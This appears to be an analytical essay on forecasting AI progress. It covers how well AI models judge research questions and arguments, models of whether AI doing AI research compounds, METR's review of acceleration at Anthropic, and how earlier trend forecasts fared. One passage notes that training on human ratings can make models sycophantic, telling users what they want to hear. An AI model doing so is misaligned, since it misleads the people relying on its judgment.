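Of the abilities AI may lack, the best measured is judgment when nobody can quickly tell whether a decision was right, such as when choosing a research question. METR (2026) saw signs of this weakness when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

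For one of the two tests of judgment in METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, METR's staff scored evaluations that AI models had designed for METR's own research. They found none good enough to use. Yet Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

Those results are compatible if a design can meet a minimum standard without being worth an organization's time, but they lead to very different forecasts. The count of usable designs has stayed at zero, so it gives no trend to extend. The grades show real improvement within a year, though two grades in words are not enough to calculate a rate. A count of zero is also weak evidence of inability. If each design had a 10% chance of being usable, a batch of 20 would contain none about one time in eight.

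In METR's other test, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably came from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which METR (2026) lists among the five tasks it gave Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Human experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central a point it attacks and how successful the attack is, and then gave it an overall rating.

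One of the texts presents an argument that supposedly derives a moral conclusion from facts alone. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts rated this critique between 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise only describes what someone believes. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the critique 0.9. The experts gave nearly full marks to a different critique, that calling all of someone's moral beliefs true, as the second premise does, is itself a moral claim.

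Cooper and colleagues scored each model by how often it ranked two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, counting a mistake more heavily when the experts saw a large difference between them. Random ratings had an error of 0.173. A January 2024 version of GPT-4 had an error of 0.152, which is 12% lower than random, and GPT-5, from August 2025, had an error of 0.080, which is 54% lower. This kind of judgment improved a great deal in 19 months, even though no computer can check whether a philosophical argument is good.

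Part of the improvement may be superficial, because a model could do fairly well by recognizing styles of writing. Critiques written by AI models were disproportionately weak, and long ones by the researchers were almost always strong. The ratings also depend heavily on Cooper, who supplied 946 of the 1,458, and the errors given here measure disagreement with Cooper.

People disagree even more about research proposals. Anthropic's TASTE test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the AI must pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers would agree with the test's answers an estimated 77% of the time, and random guessing would score 50%. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60% at its highest effort setting and 48% at its lowest. With so few pairs, luck could move a score by about ten points in either direction, so Fable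 5 was clearly worse than people but not clearly better than chance.

TASTE compares a model's first opinion, formed without discussion, with researchers' views after they had discussed their ratings. Before that discussion, the researchers' choices matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, so a researcher's first opinion might not have done much better than the model's.

### An AI that chooses experiments better than experts

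Results from October 2026 seem to point the other way. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent always ran them, so differences in programming skill could not affect the result. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

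Claude Opus 5.5 needed about 43% as much experimental compute as the best human attempts to get equally far, making it 2.3 times as efficient. AI efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. That rate implies that the leading models of that December needed roughly four times as much compute as the best human attempts, and that AI caught up around the early summer of 2026.

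The same model that beat the experts at choosing experiments was therefore only borderline at designing evaluations. The table shows how the tests differ.

| Test | What the AI decides | What tells it that a choice was bad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation design | What to measure and how | Staff scores, after the work is done | No usable designs |
| Philosophical arguments | Which critiques are good | Nothing | Worse than people |
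| TASTE | Which proposal researchers prefer | Nothing | 60%, compared with 77% for people |
| TasteVal | Which experiment to run next | The result of each experiment | 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts |

A model with good judgment about how to reach a goal may still have poor judgment about which goal to choose. In TasteVal, someone else has already chosen the question, and the model can use the result of each experiment to choose the next one. A bad choice wastes some compute, but its result still helps the model correct its plan. A model that designs an evaluation for METR has to work out what METR needs to know, and it may not find out that it guessed wrong until the staff read the finished design.

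The standards also differ, because TasteVal compares the AI with people, while METR's staff compared each design with what they would use themselves. Many human researchers might also fail to design an evaluation that METR wanted. TasteVal counts only the compute used on experiments, which favors an AI that can quickly consider a hundred possible experiments before running one, though this is a real advantage in a field where compute is scarce.

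Together, these tests suggest that the missing ability is narrower than judgment in general. AI now chooses experiments better than most experts when results come back quickly, but it still seems weak at judging what is worthwhile when nothing corrects its mistakes. Such decisions are a large part of running a company or setting a laboratory's direction, though a small part of many other jobs.

### Why training favors tasks that a computer can check

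The gap fits how developers train reasoning models. Reinforcement learning depends on knowing which of a model's attempts succeeded. A computer can test a thousand attempts at a programming problem within minutes, but a research direction might take a year to succeed or fail, and even then the outcome could be due to luck. According to Newsroom America, this is why reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

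Developers can ask people to judge the attempts instead, but this gives a weaker signal. The TASTE researchers at first agreed with each other 53% of the time when choosing the better of two proposals. If one proposal really is better and the judges make independent mistakes, that agreement rate implies that each judge is right about 62% of the time. Out of every 100 comparisons, 62 would then push the model toward better proposals and 38 toward worse ones, for a net gain of 24 steps in the right direction. An automatic check that is always right would give a net gain of 100.

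Random mistakes by judges partly cancel out over enough comparisons, but shared biases don't. If judges tend to prefer confident writing, training will make the model write more confidently whether or not its ideas improve. Cooper and colleagues raise a similar worry about sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. A model that has learned to please people could become worse at judging arguments even as its other abilities improve.

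How well trends in coding and mathematics predict general ability therefore depends heavily on transfer, meaning how much training on verifiable tasks improves other work. Developers can get better judgment as a by-product of training on mathematics and code if transfer is strong. If it is weak, AI will keep improving faster in coding and mathematics than in the rest of cognition, and forecasts based on those trends will predict general ability too early.

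Some of the most direct evidence comes from Cooper and colleagues, who compared ten pairs of models. In each pair, one model reasoned at length before rating the critiques and the other didn't. Reasoning reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one, but every difference was smaller than the margin of error. Their best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, and the benefit does not carry over to philosophical questions.

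But six of the ten comparisons used one model with its reasoning switched on and off. Switching it off removes the extra text the model writes before answering but keeps whatever it learned during training. These comparisons therefore show that longer reasoning didn't help, but not whether the training did. The other four compared separately trained versions of similar models. The reasoning version had a slightly smaller error in three of them and a slightly larger one in the fourth, so they also leave open whether the training helped.

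The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. On TASTE, Fable 5 scored 12 points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, which suggests that longer reasoning may have begun to help with questions of judgment. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference is only about 11 of the 92 pairs. WeirdML scores rose steadily and did not visibly rise faster when reinforcement learning expanded, which suggests that transfer is limited even within programming.

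Better judgment in newer models doesn't prove that training on mathematics and code transferred to judgment. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI changed the base model, the training data and the reinforcement learning, and any of these could have helped. A clean test would take two identical models, give one extra training on mathematics and code, and then compare their judgment. Developers could run this test, but outside evaluators like METR see only the finished models.

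METR's (2026) assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 is consistent with partial transfer. METR considered the model a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that tasks that require judgment are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify" (quoted by Faisal). METR has only a few such tasks, so it can't yet estimate how fast AI is improving at them.

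### An ability at zero has no trend

Forecasters can extend a trend only for tasks that AI can already partly do. In the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation often works well for such tasks but badly for tasks AI can't do at all. People who rely on extrapolation tend to imagine future AI as a better version of present AI with a few related skills added.

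Erdil gives several examples of how this went wrong. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in rules. Deep learning soon produced systems that worked without anyone understanding their internal rules. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do that left out answering questions, generating images, programming and mathematics, which were among the most prominent uses of AI nine years later.

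The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years is an example of this mistake. Acemoglu started from research suggesting that language models could affect about 20% of tasks and that automation would be worth its cost in 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. In Erdil's reconstruction of the remaining steps, a productivity gain of about 18% on those tasks raises output by roughly 0.8%, close to the published figure. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that is just a better language model. But the 20% includes only tasks that AI could affect at the time of the research, and every new ability would add more.

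Remote work has since provided a test of Erdil's argument. Erdil wrote in March 2025 that no good benchmark for remote work existed, and that a straight line through AI's poor results might put success decades or centuries away. That October, the best agent on the new Remote Labor Index succeeded at 2.5% of freelance projects. Assuming a score of zero when ChatGPT appeared three years earlier, a straight line through those two points would reach 41% in the early 2070s. Claude Fable 5.2 reached that score 13 months after the 2.5% result.

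Near-zero scores can also mislead in the other direction. The results before this rise would have looked much the same if AI had then stayed at 2.5% for twenty years. Predicting that the missing ability will arrive soon because a broad index is rising is no better supported than predicting that it will never arrive because its own score is flat. A flat score is weak evidence about future progress, since ARC scores barely rose for four years right before jumping with o3.

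To reason about abilities that AI lacks, Erdil suggests starting from what the human brain needs. The brain performs an estimated 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. Developers' largest training runs had passed that total by about 2023, and for most tasks developers also have as much data as a person sees in a lifetime. On this account, developers still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

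Erdil estimates that finding a suitable algorithm should take at most 10⁴⁵ operations, an upper limit on the useful computation that evolution could have done. Developers had probably used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in total by early 2025. Nobody knows how much more computation will be needed, so Erdil gives each remaining tenfold increase an equal chance of success. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 tenfold increases, which gives a 16% to 20% chance. Erdil halves this to about 10% to allow for errors in the method, then says the true figure should be considerably higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

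The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If developers had used 10²⁸ operations and the limit were 10³⁸ instead of 10⁴⁵, the same thousandfold growth would give a 30% chance. The calculation also treats the better algorithm as a single discovery, as Byrnes does. If AI needs several separate discoveries, the chance of having them all by 2030 is lower.

Erdil's approach may be more useful for predicting the order in which abilities arrive. Evolution has had far longer to refine seeing and moving than scientific reasoning, so Erdil expects AI to match people at science before it matches them at physical skills. Other researchers had listed science among the skills that would protect a job from language models. The mathematics results of October 2026 favor Erdil on this point. If this order continues, AI could remain weak at physical skills long after it has mastered most desk work. That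 weakness would not keep it from human-level general cognition, which covers only mental work.

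## Will AI that does AI research speed up the trend?

An AI that is weak at physical skills, or even at judging what is worth doing, can still help build a better AI. Anthropic's models already write much of the company's code, and some models choose experiments more efficiently than human experts. A better model speeds up research, which produces the next model sooner, and that model speeds up research again. If this loop is strong enough, capability trends will bend upward, and forecasts that extend the old trend will give dates that are too late. If it is weak, each round will add less than the one before.

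### A growth model of the loop

As in the model of a compute slowdown, let A be the quality of AI software. Let R be the research effort that goes into improving it each year. A simple model of progress is:

dA/dt = c × R × A^(1 − 1/r)

Here c is a constant and r is the returns to research effort. Each time the total effort so far doubles, A doubles r times. A low r means new ideas quickly become harder to find.

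Now suppose that AI does all the research, using a fixed stock of chips, and that software twice as good gets twice as much research out of those chips. Each doubling of A needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one, but AI supplies that effort twice as fast. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because this factor is then below 1, and slows when r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

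| Returns to research (r) | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for the first ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 years | 511 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 1.5 months | 1.7 years |

If r were 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 20.5 months. No real technology can improve that fast, so r would have to fall at some point, but a great deal of progress could happen first. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automated research could compress many years of progress into months.

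### Experiments need chips

The table assumes that research needs only better software. Researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes compute. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher and first author on METR's original time-horizon study, cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research is labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If AI supplies all the labor and compute stays fixed, research effort grows only as A^0.55. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r is above about 1.8. An r of 1.2 gave a rapid acceleration in the table, but here it makes each doubling take 22% longer than the one before.

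Two things weaken this constraint. Developers keep buying chips, and Kwa calculates that tripling compute every year raises research input about 1.6-fold a year even if labor doesn't change. Better algorithms also let researchers run the same experiment on less compute, so part of the compute term may grow along with A. If all of it did, the threshold would return to 1.

Greenblatt's formula also assumes that extra labor can always make up for scarce compute to some degree. Some economists treat the two as poor substitutes, more like a left shoe and a right shoe. One formula of that kind, with the same weights, is:

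research speed = 1 / (0.55/labor + 0.45/compute)

The next table compares the two formulas with compute held fixed.

| Increase in labor | Research speed, Greenblatt's formula | Research speed, poor substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 10-fold | 3.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 100-fold | 12.6 times | 2.2 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.2 times |

The formulas nearly agree when labor doubles but differ almost sixfold when it increases a hundredfold. Data from the years when developers had only human researchers can't show which is more accurate, because labor never grew that much faster than compute.

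### Faster coding, slower everything else

AI also may not speed up every stage of research equally. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa used a standard economic formula to estimate that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the other half, each becomes 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. Because research also depends on compute, Kwa estimated that the company's research would then go 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast.

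The estimate is Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with it. It could be too high if AI writes longer code for the same job, or if researchers ask for tools they barely need. If AI's code is 1.83 times as long as human code for the same job, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the gain per researcher falls to about 2.

Even so, code output rose eightfold, far more than it could have if research needed coding and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, researchers who coded infinitely fast could only double their output of code, because the other work would then fill all their time. Assuming that researchers don't waste much time on useless code, other work slows research down but doesn't prevent further gains from faster coding.

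Agents also cost money, and they use chips that could be used to train or test models. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Over 250 working days, that would be nearly $6 million per person. The cost to a developer may be much lower than the list price, but spending per researcher can't keep doubling every few months for long.

### Ideas that get harder to find

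A one-time increase in research effort speeds up progress only for a while. Suppose r is 1, software has been doubling every six months, and research effort suddenly doubles and then goes back to growing at its old rate. Progress is twice as fast at first, but researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, and half of the extra speed is gone after about three and a half months. Software ends up one doubling ahead of its old path and growing at the old rate.

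This matters for any report that AI has doubled the pace of research. To keep progress at the faster rate, AI's help has to keep growing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses this point to estimate how much AI must already be helping Anthropic if it has doubled the growth of the company's capabilities:

1. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If they used to supply half of the growth, they must improve three times as fast, and if they supplied two-thirds, two and a half times.
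2. Better algorithms depend on both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, the increase in labor must be the square of the increase in algorithmic progress. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times in the first step, which gives 4 to 9 times here.
3. Several months of fast progress have already used up some of the easier ideas, so the present figure should be higher, perhaps 10 times.

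A tenfold gain here means each researcher does ten days of work in one day, which is worth much more than hiring nine colleagues. In Kwa's formula, a 3.5-fold gain is enough to double the speed of research, partly because the formula leaves out Cotra's first and third steps. The threefold difference between the two estimates shows how little anyone knows about these quantities.

### Can the loop outrun its brakes?

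Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, have made the best-known case that AI research done by AI can speed up the trend. They think it more likely than not that returns to software research are high enough for better software to speed up its own improvement, even without more chips. Cotra argues that if AI has already made researchers ten times faster, the next models should make them faster still, and a naive extrapolation of that acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra presents this only as what the extrapolation implies and is very uncertain about every step.

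Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and writer, doubts that automating AI research will speed up the trend. Lambert expects friction to absorb much of the gain, since models, experiments and the companies that run them all become more complicated as they grow. Economists who consider compute and labor poor substitutes for each other have similar doubts. They expect automating research to give one substantial speed-up, after which the supply of chips would limit progress.

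The disagreement is over two numbers, r and how easily labor can replace compute. Both views allow the pace to double. In the second table, a tenfold gain in labor doubles the speed of research even when labor and compute are poor substitutes, but further gains in labor add almost nothing, because the formula for that case limits the speedup to 2.2 times. If Cotra is right that algorithms must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, that formula is already too pessimistic, though the bottom of Cotra's range, 2, would still fit.

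### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) notes that details about AI and its risks have mostly come from AI companies themselves. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. METR saw data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyze data.

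Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which includes models it has not released. METR compared the growth of AECI scores since October 2025 with their growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

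The main estimate is that Anthropic made almost two years of progress at the old rate in one year. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval around this estimate covers only uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty about which models to include and how widely the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies. Changing the assumption about difficulty moves the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old rate, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

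METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers. The main analysis may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, which would exaggerate the later rise and make the 1.9 partly an artifact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would leave more room for a real doubling.

Based on all its evidence, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Brinsa reports that in August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below a doubling.

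That number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including key measures of progress inside the training process. It said the details could help other developers go faster. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict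 reviewed this person's work. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, Anthropic would still be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR is confident that the company did not simply scale up training compute faster. It thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI later became the main cause. METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck covers only the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

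The public evidence for the 80% is thin. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This is close to Cotra's tenfold estimate, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

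There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though unlike Anthropic's staff, they were new to the tools. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, far below 12 times. Anthropic's staff have better models, but they were also asked about speed rather than value, and a person can work much faster on tasks that add little value. In an earlier internal survey at Anthropic, the median estimate was a fourfold gain, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely at that time.

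A rival explanation, suggested by nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic's speed-up was the same break OpenAI had in 2024, arriving later. Agents were too weak in 2024 for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's break, so Anthropic's may not have needed them either. This is compatible with METR's account of how the speed-up began, which attributes much of the late-2025 change to causes other than AI. The two accounts differ on why progress was still fast in October 2026, and METR's reasons are redacted.

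OpenAI's experience also counts against METR's conclusion. Grendel1209 (2026) observes in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding tools by about 900% from July to November, while the number of experiments per researcher nearly leveled off. If AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should show a large effect too, since its models are nearly as good. The nearly flat count is what we would expect if chips limit the number of experiments. AI could still speed up research by helping people choose better experiments, which the count doesn't measure. This is moderate evidence that bottlenecks are already limiting the speedup, and weaker evidence that AI isn't helping.

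### A steeper slope, a jump or both?

The break in Anthropic's progress could be a change in the rate of improvement, a one-time jump in capability, or both. In early 2026 the company introduced Mythos, a family of models above its Opus line. If Mythos was a one-time jump, the average rate over the year would look high even if the underlying rate never changed.

Whether a trend has steepened or jumped once makes a large difference to a forecast. Suppose a company's index used to rise by 15 points a year but rose by 30 in the past year. If its slope doubled, it should gain another 30 points next year. If it jumped 15 points once and kept its old slope, it should gain 15. If it jumped 6 points once and its slope became 1.6 times as steep, it should gain 24.

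The unreleased models make it hard to believe that capabilities jumped at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, though Mowshowitz thinks one could make that case from public models alone. Adding the latest of the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, because scores kept climbing quickly after the supposed jump. METR also considers a lasting change more plausible than a jump alone.

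A jump followed by a steeper slope also fits well. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that the slope afterward was 1.63 times as steep as before. A new model needs time to affect research, so dprkay also tried starting the new slope ten weeks after the first version of Mythos Preview, which gave a ratio of 1.69. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and may be versions of the same models. If so, they add less independent evidence than two separate models would.

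The recent slope is even steeper for Opus models alone, without Mythos, at about 35 points a year compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. But this comparison may not be cleaner, because Anthropic may be training Opus models on the output of Mythos, which would let them catch up quickly for a while. The Opus line can't keep rising faster than the Mythos line without soon overtaking it.

A real change in slope, probably combined with a jump, best explains the scores. Allowing for the jump, the new slope is closer to 1.6 times the old one than to 2 times. dprkay suspects that the speed-up was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. That would be an early sign of compounding, but the scores are too noisy to distinguish it from a single change in slope.

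### Why past trends would understate a compounding loop

People did nearly all AI research before 2025, so a line fitted to those years contains almost no information about what happens when AI's share of the work grows. METR reports that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon. Mowshowitz quotes one extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027.

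An early acceleration would be hard to notice. Suppose a time horizon has been doubling every four months, and each doubling now takes 10% less time than the one before. The first three doublings take 10.8 months instead of 12, which is only about five weeks ahead of the old trend. After two years, though, the horizon is more than six times as long as it would have been on the old trend.

AI's help has to keep growing just to sustain a faster rate of progress, so forecasters need to compare the slope of a capability trend with the amount of help to tell whether the feedback loop is getting stronger or weaker. If AI does a growing share of the research while scores rise at a constant rate, the factors slowing progress are roughly offsetting the gains from AI's help. If the rate falls even though AI does more of the research and compute keeps growing as before, the feedback loop is weakening.

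The two formulas for research speed make very different predictions. If the labor gain from AI rose from tenfold to twentyfold with the same compute, Greenblatt's formula predicts that research would speed up by 46%. The other formula, which treats labor and compute as poor substitutes, predicts only 6%. Detecting this difference would require better measures of labor gains than staff polls, and probably about a year of scores, given how wide METR's interval was after the first year. It would also require unsaturated benchmarks, and METR warns that models are increasingly saturating Anthropic's.

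OpenAI now publishes data on agent use and researchers' experiments alongside its own version of the ECI, so outsiders can begin to make this comparison for OpenAI. To make it for Anthropic, where the speed-up seems largest, they would need the figures that the company redacted.

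## How have forecasts made by extending trends turned out?

Since 2025, forecasters who extended AI trends have mostly predicted too little progress, usually because they gave too much weight to an older, slower trend. Those who expected a sudden acceleration have mostly predicted too much. Few of these forecasts have reached their target dates, though, and most of the outcomes fall within the same two years.

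### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The longest at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. Extending that trend gave somewhat under 20 hours by December, which she raised to 24 because growth might have sped up.

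Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and she no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

The latest measurement falls between her two forecasts. Faisal reports a working week (about 40 hours) for GPT-6 Astra, which is about 1.7 times the January median of 24 hours and at the edge of the forecast range. At a four-month doubling time, AI would have passed 24 hours by about the end of August, four months earlier than forecast. The March guess looks too high so far, since going from 40 hours to 100 takes nearly five months even at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

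Cotra's result depended mostly on which years she used to set the slope. On METR's old tasks, extending the trend since 2019 from Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026 gives a horizon of 20 hours. Using the trend since 2023 gives 26 hours, and using the trend since 2024 gives 62. A forecast based only on data since the 2024 speed-up would have overshot by about as much as Cotra undershot. Her error is also smaller than the factor of 2.3 by which errors in the human task times could shift any horizon, according to ErnestScribbler's analysis. She underestimated what METR would report, but her error is weaker evidence of how far she misjudged AI's real ability.

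### A jump that didn't come

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year. Developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and training larger base models, and he thought this could plausibly produce an eight-hour time horizon by August. That month GPT-5 came out with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and Greenblatt reported that progress in 2025 had involved no very large jumps. AI time horizons passed eight hours by February 2026, about six months after the date he had considered plausible. He gave no probability for the eight-hour figure, so it is hard to say how wrong he was.

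He then made the opposite error and forecast growth that was too slow. Horizons had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, but he suspected that much of this growth was a single gain from o3, and he expected them to double about every 170 days over the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, that rate gives a horizon of about 15 hours by November 2026, or 24 hours after allowing for METR's change of tasks. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours, well above both.

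His odds that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029 moved accordingly. He cut them from 25% to 15% in August 2025, then raised them to just under 30% in 2026, as he explained in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering). He described his guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable". The missing jump was good evidence against a sudden leap in 2025, but he also took it as a reason to expect slower growth afterward, and that expectation proved wrong.

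Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown that had not happened by November either, though the forecast still has a year left.

### AI 2027 and its steepening curve

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. One of the forecasts behind it used a faster-than-exponential curve for the time horizon, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

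Critics soon noticed that progress was slower than the scenario had forecast. In August 2025, a commenter in the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the published graph showed an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of that year. GPT-5's time horizon was 25 minutes. Another commenter noted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, were also well below the scenario's forecast.

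Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, checked its predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, they estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. If AI takes twelve months to get as far as the scenario does in eight, the pace is 67%. The overall pace was about 65%. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its annualized revenue (a month's revenue times twelve) was $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

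The curve on the time-horizon graph was also drawn incorrectly. The 80% horizon was moving at 66% of the pace on the published graph, but at 104% of the pace on the central path of the model behind it. The critics were right about the graph, but by early 2026 they had not shown that the model was wrong.

The rest of 2026 was a harder test, because a faster-than-exponential curve stays close to an ordinary exponential at first and then rises much faster. The same central path reaches an 80% horizon of 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged in October that a forecast of six hours for that date was on track. If that forecast proves right, the curve is about twenty times too high, or more than 15 months ahead at the current doubling time. METR's 80% horizons are unreliable, but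 probably not enough to explain the whole gap.

Other parts of the scenario have since come true early. Todd notes that the scenario predicted the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. After METR's study of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the scenario. But the scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently had not happened.

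Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the overall pace from 65% to about 75% in July 2026, then gave a range of 70% to 90% in August. Some of this rise may come from a change of method, because they dropped old predictions from the August comparison, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had been among the scenario's clearest misses.

### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

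The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Most of them concern the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for it was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030.

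A faster trend explains only part of that change. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, after METR revised its tasks and new models stayed on the fast trend. He also lowered, from three years to one, the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, lowering that requirement brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his revision.

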